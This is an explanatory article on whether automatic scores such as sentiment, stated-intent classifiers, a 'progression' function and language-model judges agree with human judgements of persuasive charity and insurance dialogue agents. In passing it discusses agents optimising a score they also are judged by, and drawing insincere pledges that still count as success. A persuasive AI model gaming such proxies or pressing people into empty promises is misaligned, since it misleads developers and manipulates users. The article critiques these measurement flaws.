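# Whether automatic metrics capture human judgements of persuasive AI dialogue

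## Persuasive dialogue agents and the ways of scoring them

A persuasive dialogue agent is a program that converses with a person to change what they believe or do. The party trying to persuade is called the persuader, and the other party is the persuadee. *The Future of Cognitive Strategy-enhanced Persuasive Dialogue Agents* (2024), a survey of the field, lists uses including charity fundraising, emotional support, competitive debate, and film and product recommendations.

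Developers need to know whether one version of an agent persuades better than another. They can have people talk to both, but that is slow and expensive, and for some purposes, such as testing how well a model can defraud people, it would be unethical. Many developers therefore use software to do the scoring. *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation*, a 2026 review, counts 30 such methods, none needing human participants, across 27 papers. Whether the scores track what people report and do depends on which reports and actions one considers and how one defines "track".

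### The Persuasion For Good task

Much research on persuasive agents builds on one set of conversations between people. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned one person in each pair to persuade the other to donate part of their payment to the charity Save the Children. The researchers wanted to see how people persuade before building an agent to do it. Persuaders received tips on persuasion strategies, with example sentences, while persuadees knew only that they would talk about a charity. Each participant had to take at least ten turns. Afterwards, both privately entered how much they wanted to donate, up to their full payment.

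The researchers collected 1,017 conversations from 1,285 participants in two months. Donations came from 545 of the persuadees (54%) and 424 of the persuaders (42%), and averaged 35 cents.

Besides the dialogue and the donation, the dataset includes survey answers and annotations. Before the conversation, each participant answered 62 questions about personality, moral values and decision-making style. Afterwards, they gave their age, income and other background details, and said how engaging they had found the conversation. For 300 of the conversations, research assistants also went through the text sentence by sentence, labelling the persuader's strategies (ten in all, including appeals to logic, to emotion and to the charity's credibility) and noting whether the persuadee agreed to donate, and how much. These notes on agreement record the persuadee's stated intent, which the persuader could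 read in the conversation. Persuadees entered their actual donation later, in a box the persuader never saw, and some who had promised money entered less than they had promised, or nothing.

Researchers then built agents to play the persuader. *Seamlessly Integrating Factual Information and Social Content with Persuasive Dialogue* (2022) describes a chatbot built on these data. A different agent, designed to solicit charitable donations, scored better than its baseline in automatic tests, but people were less willing to use it again. This result is the reason for asking how far the automatic tests can be trusted.

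### From the words to the money

The measures can usefully be ordered from those closest to the text of the conversation to those closest to the outcome, which for a charity is money.

Automatic indicators, the measures closest to the text, are numbers that software computes from a conversation without human ratings. Examples include a sentiment score, which is a classifier's estimate of how positive or negative an utterance is, and a language model's rating of how persuasive the agent was. These indicators take little effort to compute and anyone can rerun them, but they may not track persuasion in the way one would expect. When Wang and colleagues ran a rule-based sentiment analyser over the persuaders' sentences, appeals to emotion averaged 0.22 on its negative scale and only 0.10 on its positive one, because persuaders were describing children in war zones. Rewarding an agent for cheerful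 wording would therefore steer it away from such appeals. A feature associated with donating also doesn't necessarily cause it. Of the ten persuasion strategies, only information about how to donate had a significant positive association with giving, and the researchers point out that people who asked how to donate may have already meant to give.

Another method is third-party rating, in which people who took no part in the dialogue read the transcript and judge it. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), for instance, ranks 22 debaters using 9,702 judgements of which of two samples was more persuasive. Outside readers can say whether an argument looks convincing, but they aren't being asked to give anything up.

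The persuadee can judge the agent directly, so their ratings are a step closer to measuring persuasion. These ratings cover how friendly the agent was, whether the user would talk to it again, and how convincing they found it (perceived persuasiveness). Stated intent is closer still, though people may say yes to be polite or to end the conversation. Attitude change is the difference between a person's stated view before and after the conversation, compared with the same difference in a control group, because people's answers can shift even without the conversation. The Persuasion For Good surveys don't ask about the charity both before and after the conversation, so their data cannot be used to measure attitude change.

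The last way to score an agent is by users' behaviour, which in the charity task is the amount they donate. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) proposes similar measures for other kinds of agent, such as how often users follow a system's recommendations and how often they use it.

This ordering is by distance, not quality. The charity cares about behaviour, but behaviour is a noisy measure of the agent because whether someone gives depends heavily on who they are. Wang and colleagues found that more agreeable people, and people who put more weight on caring for others, were more likely to donate. A yes or no at the end of a conversation also gives very little evidence of which of the persuader's sentences affected the decision. With enough people, and random assignment to agents, the differences between people average out. With thirty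 people per agent they may well not, and a good rating scale could then be more informative.

### Who talks to the agent, and who judges

Evaluators also choose where the conversations come from. According to *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021), the most popular approach is static evaluation, in which a rater sees a fixed stretch of dialogue between two people and judges one reply that the system generated for it. This can miss failures that build up over a conversation. In *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019) give the example of a chatbot that answers "you're weird" with "i'm sorry". That is fine as a single reply, but in a live conversation the chatbot kept apologising whatever the user wrote.

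Interactive evaluation avoids this by letting the agent hold a whole conversation, and it comes in three forms.

In human-bot evaluation, a person talks to the agent and usually rates it afterwards. This method is the closest to real use and the hardest to run. Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2020) note in *Spot The Bot* that the organisers of one chatbot competition discarded half of their human-bot conversations for low quality.

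In bot-bot evaluation, two chatbots talk to each other. Deriu and colleagues mixed conversations like these with some between people, then asked human judges whether each speaker was a person or a bot.

In self-play, one model speaks for both sides. Ghandeharioun and colleagues fed each chatbot's replies back to it as the next input, for 100 conversations of ten turns, and scored the results with software. In a donation task, the same model would argue for the donation and decide whether to make it, with no payment to lose. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) reports that, even in ordinary chat, self-play results correlate highly with results from human conversations for most systems, but not all.

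Who talks to the agent and who judges the conversation are separate choices. People can rate self-play, and software can rate the agent's conversations with people. Readers therefore can't tell from "we evaluated the agent in conversation" who talked to the agent or who judged it.

### Agreement at three levels

A claim that a metric agrees with human judgement could mean that it picks out the better utterances, conversations, or systems. A metric can succeed at one of these and fail at another.

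Evaluators often average ratings at one level to get a score for the next. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022) scores a conversation by the mean rating of its turns, and a chatbot by the mean rating of all turns in all its conversations. But averaged turn ratings may not match how people rate a whole conversation. *What is wrong with you?* (2022) compares the two using human ratings and finds correlations of only 0.45 and 0.48, depending on the coefficient. Different people supplied the two sets of ratings, so some of the gap may be a difference between raters. Even so, a metric that reproduced the turn ratings perfectly would, when averaged, have the same correlations with the dialogue ratings.

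Then there is the question of what to hold fixed. Write $x_{ij}$ for the metric's score of agent $i$ in conversation $j$, $z_{ij}$ for the human score, and $c$ for a correlation coefficient, with $N$ agents and $M$ conversations each. The system-level correlation first averages each agent's scores and then compares the averages:

$$r_{\text{system}} = c\big((\bar{x}_1,\dots,\bar{x}_N),\,(\bar{z}_1,\dots,\bar{z}_N)\big)$$

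Below the system level, definitions differ. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) defines an item-level correlation that takes one system at a time, correlates metric and human scores across its outputs, and averages over systems. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) defines a sample-level correlation that takes one input at a time, correlates across the systems' outputs, and averages over inputs. These sound like the same thing. They can have opposite signs, as in this invented case of two agents and three opening messages:

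| | Opening 1 | Opening 2 | Opening 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, people (1–5) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Agent A, metric (0–1) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Agent B, people (1–5) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent B, metric (0–1) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The metric ranks each agent's conversations in the same order as people do, so the correlation within each agent is +1. For each opening, however, the metric scores agent A higher and people score agent B higher, so the correlation within each opening is −1. The system-level correlation is also −1, though the example is extreme because with only two agents it has to be +1 or −1. A writing style common to all of agent A's output is enough to cause this disagreement, if it raises the metric's score without raising human ratings.

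The level at which a metric needs to match human judgements depends on how it is used. Someone choosing between two finished agents needs it to match at the system level. If an agent uses the metric to choose among candidate replies, the metric has to correctly score alternative replies at the same point in the same conversation.

A metric can also reach a high system-level correlation simply because the comparison includes some very bad systems, which almost any metric will rank last. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) gives the example of a standard word-overlap metric in summarisation, whose correlation with human judgements falls to nearly zero among systems with close scores. A similar pattern appears when automatic persuasion tests are compared with one another. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and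 De Bie (2026) ran nine published tests on the same fifteen language models. Among the eight tests with stable scores, the average correlation between two tests' rankings was 0.35 for the ten models that the researchers ran locally, which included all the small ones, and 0.00 for the five frontier models. Developers mostly compare a new agent with a slightly older one, so they usually face the harder task of ranking similar systems.

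### The statistics, and two cautions

Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Spearman's correlation does the same for ranks, so it reaches 1 whenever the two sets put everything in the same order, even if the gaps between scores differ. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* finds that any two correlation measures lead to different rankings of the metrics under test.

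Cohen's kappa is the usual statistic for labels such as "agreed to donate" or "did not". It measures how often two raters agree, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. If two raters each label 80% of conversations "agreed", they will match on 68% of them by chance. An observed match of 80% then gives a kappa of (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but allows any number of raters, missing labels and ordered scales. Wang and colleagues' four research assistants reached an alpha above 0.70 for every category on a set of practice conversations, then divided up the rest. Agreement on judgements of quality tends to be far lower. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues asked crowd workers which of two chatbot replies was better, the median kappa was 0.176 for chatbots trained on film dialogue and 0.120 for those trained on Reddit.

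The first caution concerns the number of systems. Take a metric that correlates at 0.7 with human ratings across six agents, which sounds good. To get a 95% interval, one converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly normal (Fisher's transformation), steps 1.96 standard errors each way, and converts back:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+0.7}{1-0.7} \approx 0.867, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{6-3}} \approx 0.577$$

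The interval for $z$ runs from −0.26 to 2.00, which corresponds to a correlation between about −0.26 and 0.96. The data are therefore compatible with a nearly perfect metric and with one that is weakly negatively correlated with human judgements. More conversations per agent would make each agent's average more precise, but the correlation would still be based on only six agents. At a correlation of 0.7, the interval excludes zero only with nine or more agents.

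Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared twelve chatbots. Their self-play score correlated with people's ratings of the chatbots at just above 0.7. With twelve systems, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.21 to 0.91. This interval is a little too narrow, since the formula assumes independent cases and the twelve were variants of three designs. The result is evidence for the score, but it doesn't show whether the relation is weak or strong.

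The second caution works in the metric's favour. Human ratings contain noise, and no metric can predict noise. The classical formula for this effect, attenuation, is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_{\text{metric}} \times R_{\text{human}}}$$

where each $R$ is a reliability, the share of the variation in a set of scores that is not measurement noise. Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, had 40 crowd workers rate chatbot replies for readability on a six-point scale. Reliability was 0.75 if raters only had to order the replies consistently, and 0.59 if they also had to use the same part of the scale. Give the metric a perfect reliability of 1, and the highest correlation it could show is $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$ in the one case and $\sqrt{0.59} \approx 0.77$ in the other. A metric with a true correlation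 of 0.7 would show up as 0.61 or 0.54. The lower figures apply when different raters score different conversations, because then a lenient rater looks like a good agent.

So a middling correlation between a metric and human ratings may reflect disagreement among the raters as much as weaknesses in the metric. A rough check is to compare the raters with each other. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) randomly splits its human raters into two halves and plots one half's scores against the other's, alongside plots of each metric's scores against the human scores.

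The formula can also be used to correct an observed correlation for noise. Dividing the correlation by the square root estimates what it would be without noise, and if the result is still low, noise does not explain the low correlation. Dementaviciute and colleagues did this for their persuasion tests. The average correlation between two tests, over all fifteen models, was 0.25. Corrected for noise, it was 0.29, well below the 0.7 that they take as a sign that two tests measure the same thing.

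## How sentiment, stated intent and progress are computed from a transcript

*Towards a Progression-Aware Autonomous Dialogue Agent* (Sanders, Strzalkowski and colleagues, 2022) describes the charity agent that beat its baseline in automatic tests but that people were later less willing to use again. The agent uses language models that were ordinary in 2022 and are small by current standards. DialoGPT, a model with 762 million parameters trained on Reddit conversations, generates the replies. RoBERTa, a 2019 model that developers adapt to classify or score text, provides the measurements. The researchers trained DialoGPT further on the Persuasion For Good conversations and added a marker for each role, so the same model can generate either the persuader's or the persuadee's lines.

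They proposed that a persuader should choose its next reply based on whether the conversation is going well, so the agent needs a number to represent this. Their number combines the donation with other facts about the conversation, including its sentiment, which makes some of their results hard to interpret.

### Sentiment

The sentiment classifier is a RoBERTa model that its makers trained to label tweets. For each utterance it outputs the probabilities that the text is negative, neutral or positive. Sanders and colleagues multiply these by −1, 0 and 1 and add up the results:

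$$s = (-1)\,p_{\text{neg}} + 0\,p_{\text{neu}} + 1\,p_{\text{pos}} = p_{\text{pos}} - p_{\text{neg}}$$

An utterance with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 scores 0.5. A dialogue's sentiment is the average score of its utterances, and averaging only one speaker's utterances gives that speaker's sentiment.

The calculation loses some information. An utterance that is certainly neutral and one that is equally likely to be positive or negative both score 0. Averaging also gives "have a nice day" as much weight as a refusal.

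Some evidence suggests that classifiers of this kind agree with people about tone. In *Towards a Sentiment-Aware Conversational Agent*, Dias, Pereira and colleagues (2022) built chatbots designed to reply with a suitable emotion, such as joy or anger. They used a classifier to check whether the replies expressed the right emotion, then asked seven annotators the same question about replies to 40 inputs from each of two datasets. Across four versions of the chatbot, the classifier-based scores correlated with the annotators' answers at 0.80 and 0.83 (for two ways of averaging the scores) on private Facebook chats, and at 0.98 or more on dialogues from websites for practising English.

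Dias and colleagues compared only four systems, a limitation they acknowledge, so the correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval from about −0.70 to nearly 1. The highest correlation, 0.997, is more certain, with an interval that starts at about 0.84. But only two of the four chatbots received the correct emotion as an input, so the correlations mostly reflect the large gap between those two and the other two. The two chatbots without this input had nearly equal scores on the Facebook chats, and the classifier and the annotators ranked them in opposite orders. The annotators also judged only whether a reply suited the conversation and which emotion it expressed, not whether they liked the chatbot, and the chatbot wasn't trying to persuade them of anything.

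### Stated intent

To count successful conversations, Sanders and colleagues trained another RoBERTa model to classify whether the persuadee said they would donate. Its input includes only the persuadee's utterances. This prevents the persuader's talk of giving from being counted, but it also leaves out the questions that replies such as "sure, that sounds good" answer.

The researchers trained the classifier on actual donations, labelling a dialogue 1 if the persuadee had donated anything and 0 otherwise. For validation and testing, they used hand-verified labels of what persuadees had said they would give. A dialogue in which the persuadee promised a dollar but gave nothing would therefore be labelled 0 in training and 1 in testing.

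This mismatch seems to have done little harm, since the classifier reached an accuracy of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.89 on the test set. (F1 combines the share of its "yes" labels that are right with the share of true "yes" cases it finds.) Promising and giving probably coincide often enough in the data that learning to predict one is close to learning to recognise the other.

There is less evidence that the classifier works on simulated conversations, which is what the researchers needed it for. They read 30 of these, chosen at random, and found that it had labelled 26 (87%) correctly. With so few cases, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 70% to 95%.

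Before training the model that estimates progress, the researchers removed dialogues with donations outside the permitted range of $0 to $2. They also used a text-matching rule to remove dialogues in which the persuadee promised a dollar amount and then gave nothing. These filters cut the dataset from 1,017 dialogues to 751. The paper doesn't mention removing broken promises from the intent classifier's data. If they were left in, some clear promises in the training set were labelled 0, which would make the classifier a little too likely to predict "no".

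### The acceptability score

Sanders and colleagues did not want to judge a conversation by the donation alone. A persuadee may be friendly and interested but unable to afford a gift, and they thought a fundraiser could reasonably call that outcome acceptable. Their acceptability score starts with the donation and adds every other attribute of the conversation, weighted by its covariance with the donation:

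$$\text{ACC}_D = \text{prim}_D + \sum_i \text{Cov}(\text{prim},\text{attr}_i)\; v_{D,i}$$

Here $\text{prim}_D$ is the persuadee's donation in dialogue $D$, and $v_{D,i}$ is the value of attribute $i$ in $D$. The attributes include the persuader's own donation, sentiment, and each participant's 23 scores for personality, values and decision-making style. The researchers first rescale every variable to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so each covariance equals a Pearson correlation.

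Take an invented case with only two extra attributes. Suppose persuadee sentiment correlates with donating at 0.3 and persuadee agreeableness at 0.1:

| | Donation (weight 1) | Sentiment (weight 0.3) | Agreeableness (weight 0.1) | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives, but is curt | 1.2 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 1.05 |
| Gives nothing, is warm | −0.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Gives nothing, is curt | −0.6 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.00 |

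Neither of the last two conversations raised any money, but their scores differ by 1.1. Most of that gap comes from sentiment, as the researchers intended. One benefit they mention is that including sentiment encourages the agent to be courteous.

The formula counts personality scores towards "success", even though they date from before the conversation and nothing the persuader says can change them. Its weights also ignore overlap between attributes. If agreeable people also write more cheerfully, the formula counts much of the same tendency twice, whereas a regression would adjust for the overlap. And with 577 training dialogues, a trait unrelated to donating will typically show a correlation of around 0.04 in either direction by chance, so it gets a small weight too.

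### The progression function

Nobody knows the donation during a conversation, so the progression function estimates the final acceptability score from the text so far. Sanders and colleagues built this function in two ways.

One version compares the conversation with groups of past ones. It turns each utterance into a list of 768 numbers (an embedding) such that utterances with similar meanings get similar numbers, then takes a weighted average over the dialogue:

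$$\mathbf{u}_D = U^{T}\,\text{softmax}(\mathbf{r})$$

$U$ holds the utterance embeddings, and $\mathbf{r}$ holds evenly spaced numbers from 0 to $\beta$. The softmax turns these numbers into weights that sum to 1 and are larger for later utterances. Setting $\beta = 0.3$ worked best on the validation data, and it gives the last utterance only about 1.35 times the weight of the first.

A standard clustering method then sorts the finished training dialogues into 21 groups, and each group gets the average acceptability of its members, $v_i$ (leaving out the extremes). For a new conversation, the nearer it is to the centre $\mathbf{c}_i$ of a group, the more that group counts:

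$$\mathbf{p} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{1}{\lVert \mathbf{u}-\mathbf{c}_i\rVert}\right), \qquad \text{PROG}(\mathbf{u}) = \frac{\sum_i v_i\,p_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

With three groups scoring 1.0, 0 and −0.8, and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the estimate is 0.5 + 0 − 0.16 = 0.34.

In the other, simpler version, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict the acceptability score directly from the text. The best variant, RoBERTa-large-adapted, had extra training on dialogue from books.

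On 174 test dialogues, the best variant's predictions were off by an average of 0.95 standard deviations of the donation. The researchers also fitted a straight line to each dialogue's progression values. The correlation between the line's slope and the final acceptability score was 0.57 for RoBERTa-large-adapted and 0.40 for the clustering version.

These tests compare the function with a score that the researchers had defined themselves. To compare it with people's judgement, they had three annotators from their own lab, two graduate students and a postdoc, go through twelve test dialogues. The annotators marked each sentence −1, 0 or +1 according to whether it moved the conversation away from the goal, left it where it was, or moved it closer. Average agreement between them, once the researchers had combined the marks within each of the 244 utterances, was a kappa of 0.57. Adding up an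 annotator's marks over a dialogue gives a curve to set against the function's own. The correlations with the three annotators were:

| | Clustering version | RoBERTa-large-adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Value at each utterance | 0.09, 0.06, 0.12 | 0.49, 0.37, 0.59 |
| Change from one utterance to the next | 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 | 0.21, 0.24, 0.29 |
| Slope over the whole dialogue | 0.04, −0.03, −0.02 | 0.51, 0.26, 0.52 |

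The clustering version's slopes agreed moderately with acceptability scores but had almost no relation to the annotators' slopes. Twelve dialogues are too few to be conclusive, but this suggests that validating a metric only against another computed score can be misleading.

RoBERTa-large-adapted does better, with an average utterance-level correlation of 0.48, which is respectable given how much the annotators disagreed. However, both curves carry over earlier values, so a conversation that starts badly can keep them both low for a long time. The second row of the table avoids this by comparing only changes, and the correlation there is about 0.25. That comparison is closer to what an agent needs when it chooses a reply, but it isn't a direct test because the annotators never compared alternative replies at the same point in a conversation. For the slopes, the average correlation over twelve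 dialogues is 0.43, with a 95% interval from about −0.19 to 0.81.

Some of the disagreement comes from the task itself. In one dialogue in the paper, the persuadee refuses several times, says that small change won't help those children, and finally tells the persuader to "go ahead and take .50" if it makes them happy. How well that conversation went depends on whether it is judged by the donation or by the persuadee's goodwill. The researchers argue that the function's low values are defensible in cases like this, although the annotators agreed with one another and their judgements differed from the function's values.

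### Choosing replies with rollouts

The agent uses the progression function to look ahead. A rollout is a simulated continuation of the conversation, and the researchers call their smaller setting 2x2x3: two candidate replies, two rollouts for each, three utterances per rollout. When it is the persuader's turn, the agent goes through these steps:

1. DialoGPT writes two candidate replies.
2. For each candidate, DialoGPT twice writes the next three utterances, playing both speakers.
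3. The progression function scores each of the four simulated continuations.
4. The agent averages the two scores for each candidate and sends the candidate with the higher average.

If one candidate's rollouts score 0.4 and 0.8 and the other's score 1.1 and −0.3, the averages are 0.6 and 0.4, so the agent sends the first candidate. It generates 12 simulated utterances for each one it sends, or 45 in the larger 3x3x5 setting.

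Earlier negotiation agents used rollouts to maximise the value of the items they won, which software can calculate directly from the deal. Fundraising has no such number until the person has decided whether to donate, so the agent uses the progression function instead. If the function's scores don't reflect how well conversations are going, the agent will steer towards the wrong ones.

### The self-play results

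Sanders and colleagues tested the agent in self-play, with DialoGPT as both persuader and persuadee. They removed 41 of the 174 test dialogues because the persuadee had already pledged money within the first ten utterances. For each of the other 133, DialoGPT received the first ten utterances, written by people, and generated ten more. Only the persuader could use rollouts. The researchers ran each dialogue five times in each of three settings (no rollouts, 2x2x3 rollouts and 3x3x5 rollouts), producing 1,995 dialogues.

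| | No rollouts | 2x2x3 | 3x3x5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Persuader sentiment | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Dialogues with stated intent to donate | 38% | 45% | 47% |

The persuadee's sentiment averaged 0.44 without rollouts and was also higher with them (p < 0.01 in both settings). All the other differences from the baseline were significant at p < 0.01, except stated intent under 2x2x3 (p < 0.05). The larger setting requires almost four times as much simulation as the smaller one but adds only two percentage points of stated intent.

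A rise from 38% to 45% means about nine more pledges in every 133 conversations. Some pledges are vague. In one printed example from the 3x3x5 setting, the persuadee promises to "research them later and donate", and ends by saying it may give "sometime in the future". In another, the persuadee asks "How do i donate?" twice. The persuader says there is no need to donate yet, then asks for $2 in its next turn and gets it. Both conversations count as successes, although a real person might have found the second baffling.

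### How much of the improvement is built in

The progression score was almost bound to rise because Sanders and colleagues used the same trained model to choose the replies and to score the finished dialogues. They had trained 33 versions of the model from different random starting points, so they could easily have run a partial check by scoring with another version. Their code release, LACAI's *Towards a Progression-Aware Autonomous Dialogue Agent*, includes the full text of the self-play dialogues, so anyone can rescore them with a different model.

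Part of the rise in sentiment is also built into the method. Sentiment is one of the attributes in the acceptability score, the progression function was trained to predict that score, and rollouts select the reply with the best predicted score. The researchers give this as the explanation. They also used the same tweet classifier to prepare the training data and to measure the result, so if it overrates some kinds of wording, the agent may have learned to use them. It is unknown how much of the 0.11 increase would remain without these effects. Training a progression function on donations alone and repeating the test would give some idea, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

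Stated intent is better evidence because it isn't part of the acceptability score. It isn't fully independent, since the intent classifier and the progression function both learned from donations in the same conversations and may share mistakes. Random classifier errors would make the gain look smaller than it is. For example, if the classifier mislabels 10% of true pledges and 10% of true non-pledges in every setting, the observed rates of 38% and 45% correspond to true rates of 35% and about 44%. But if friendly non-committal answers are more likely to be mislabelled as pledges, an agent that brings out friendlier answers will have more of them wrongly counted as pledges. The check of 30 dialogues is too small to rule this out.

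The agent uses DialoGPT to predict how the persuadee will react, and DialoGPT also plays the persuadee in the test. This gives the agent an advantage it would not have when talking to a person. Sanders and colleagues warn that people may not respond as DialoGPT does and call for human evaluation, which Sanders, Schwartz and colleagues (2023) later carried out in *Towards a Proper Evaluation of Automated Conversational Systems*.

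Removing the broken promises makes this worse. In the remaining data, every promised dollar amount led to a donation, apart from any cases the text-matching rule missed. A progression function trained on those data has little chance to learn the difference between a sincere promise and one made to end the conversation. If an agent pushes harder and gets more insincere promises, the function will still score it well. Self-play can't correct this because no money changes hands.

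The sentiment result mainly shows that rollouts find replies that score well on the function, as designed. The stated intent result suggests that these replies also draw more pledges from DialoGPT. Neither result is direct evidence of how a person would react.

### What newer systems report

In *PersuaRL*, Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) use the customer's sentiment to help decide what a motor insurance sales agent says, instead of reporting it as a result. Small "expert" models label the customer's sentiment and intent, pick out key terms and suggest a persuasion strategy. A selector learns which of these experts to consult at each turn, and a generator writes the reply.

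The selector learns from a reward with five parts: fit with the persuasion strategy (weight 0.15), fit with the customer's intent (0.15), relevance to the conversation (0.20), avoiding repetition (0.15), and a language-model judge's rating of persuasiveness (0.35). The researchers chose these weights without using human opinion, by trying nine combinations and keeping the one with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. That combination scored 3.91723, and the runner-up, which gave the judge a weight of only 0.2, scored 3.91726.

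Most of the automatic results are overlap scores such as BLEU-2, which measures how many words and word pairs a reply shares with a reference reply. GPT-4o drafted most of the reference conversations and people then filtered them, so a high score means the reply resembles GPT-4o's sales talk. The other automatic measures are variety of wording and a rating from a second language-model judge.

Kirti and colleagues discuss the danger of circularity and argue that the reward only affects which experts the selector consults, while the generator learns only from the reference replies. This leaves much less room for gaming the score than in the charity agent, which chose its replies directly by the optimised score. The problem remains, though, because the selector still favours experts that earn a higher reward.

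They also asked annotators with experience of insurance dialogues to rate 30% of the test set on five qualities, including persuasive effectiveness. The main evaluation puts the automatic scores and these ratings in separate tables and doesn't correlate them. The published averages allow a rough comparison, because nine versions of the agent appear in both tables. There are three underlying language models, each used as it comes, after ordinary fine-tuning, and with PersuaRL:

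| | BLEU-2 | Language-model judge | Persuasive effectiveness, rated by people (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, as it comes | 0.106 | 2.86 | 2.13 |
| Llama 3B, fine-tuned | 0.339 | 3.48 | 2.46 |
| Llama 3B, PersuaRL | 0.398 | 3.95 | 4.36 |
| Qwen 3B, as it comes | 0.090 | 2.66 | 2.29 |
| Qwen 3B, fine-tuned | 0.305 | 3.28 | 2.86 |
| Qwen 3B, PersuaRL | 0.375 | 3.81 | 4.23 |
| Mistral 24B, as it comes | 0.043 | 3.02 | 2.53 |
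| Mistral 24B, fine-tuned | 0.324 | 3.65 | 3.10 |
| Mistral 24B, PersuaRL | 0.355 | 4.12 | 4.54 |

Across the nine versions, the human ratings correlate at 0.75 with BLEU-2 and at 0.90 with the judge. These figures overstate the agreement, because they mostly reflect that human and automatic scores are both highest for PersuaRL and lowest for the untrained models. Within each of the three types of training, Llama has the highest BLEU-2 score, but people rate Mistral the most persuasive, and the judge also ranks it first.

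The sizes of the gains also differ between the automatic scores and the human ratings. For Llama, fine-tuning raises BLEU-2 by 0.23, and the step to PersuaRL adds another 0.06. Fine-tuning also accounts for somewhat more than half of the rise in the judge's score. In the human ratings, fine-tuning adds 0.33 points and PersuaRL adds 1.90. A developer with only the automatic scores would have concluded that PersuaRL, the expensive part of the system, mattered less than fine-tuning.

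The human judgements in this comparison came from annotators reading transcripts, not from customers deciding whether to buy insurance. The agent's replies also never affected what the customer said next, because at each turn the researchers gave the agent the reference conversation up to that point. Kirti and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave studies with live users to future work.

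Other developers do compare a metric with human labels, though not always labels of persuasion. *Stop Training Against Soft Users* (2026) reports on a system trained in self-play on tasks including Persuasion For Good. It measures the success rate, the number of turns, and a stricter success rate that accounts for whether the simulated user behaved rationally. Human annotators checked the rationality judge on 100 charity dialogues and agreed with it on 91.8% of the turns they could decide (kappa 0.80). Across whole dialogues, the Spearman correlation was 0.81. This is good agreement about whether a simulated persuadee is behaving sensibly, but the paper cautions that it doesn't establish how the system would perform with real users.

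## What people said after talking to the agent

For the human evaluation, Sanders and colleagues recruited 30 students at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and gave each a $5 gift card. Fifteen talked to the agent with 2x2x3 rollouts, and the other fifteen talked to the same DialoGPT model without rollouts. The students didn't know which version they had. Both versions generated text with the same settings as in self-play, so the rollouts were the only intended difference between the groups.

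Each student chatted with the agent by text for 5 to 15 turns. The researchers said nothing beforehand about a charity, whereas the persuadees in Persuasion For Good knew that a charity would be the topic. The agent therefore had to bring up the charity with people who weren't expecting it. Self-play hadn't tested this, because every simulated conversation continued from ten utterances that people had written.

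Afterwards, the students answered 19 questions on a five-point scale. Two were about whether they would give to the charity in the future and whether the conversation had increased their desire to give. The paper reports no actual donations, so these answers are its closest measure of giving. Five questions were about the agent as a persuader, including whether it was convincing, whether it tried to pressure them, and whether they would use it again. The other twelve covered the agent's social skills, such as friendliness and confidence, and the quality and speed of its replies.

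### How the researchers compared the groups

With 15 people per group, one unusual questionnaire can shift an average. The researchers therefore used an algorithm to score how unusual each student's answers were, taken together, and dropped any questionnaire above the 95th percentile for its group. Unless there are ties, this rule removes the most unusual questionnaire in a group of 15, even if nothing is wrong with it. It removed one from each of the two groups, leaving 14 in each.

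They then collapsed the five-point answers to three points. The paper doesn't say how, but the natural way is to merge "agree" with "strongly agree" and do the same at the other end. This hides some differences (a move from 4 to 5 no longer counts) and magnifies others. Finally, they ran a one-sided t-test on each question, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in one particular direction. Four questions came out at or below the 5% level:

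| Question | Rollout agent, compared with baseline | One-sided p | Approximate size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good response speed | Lower | below 0.01 | More than 0.9 standard deviations |
| Would use again | Lower | 0.015 | 0.87 |
| Friendly | Higher | 0.036 | 0.71 |
| Confident | Higher | 0.050 | 0.65 |

The sizes don't appear in the paper. They follow from the p-values, on the assumption that answers varied about equally in the two groups.

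### Comparing the answers with self-play

Of the self-play results, the one for sentiment best matched the students' ratings. Rollouts had raised the persuader's sentiment in self-play, and the students found the rollout agent friendlier. Sanders and colleagues also count its higher confidence rating as agreement with self-play, but this is less convincing because a hesitant sentence can be as cheerful as a confident one. Ratings of how well-intentioned and trustworthy the agent was, which might be expected to rise with friendliness, showed no significant difference.

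The argument also has a gap, because the paper doesn't report sentiment scores for the students' own conversations. If the rollout agent was no more positive than the baseline when it talked to people, its higher friendliness rating would have to come from something else, and the match with self-play would be a coincidence. Running the sentiment classifier on the 30 transcripts would have shown whether the agent was more positive.

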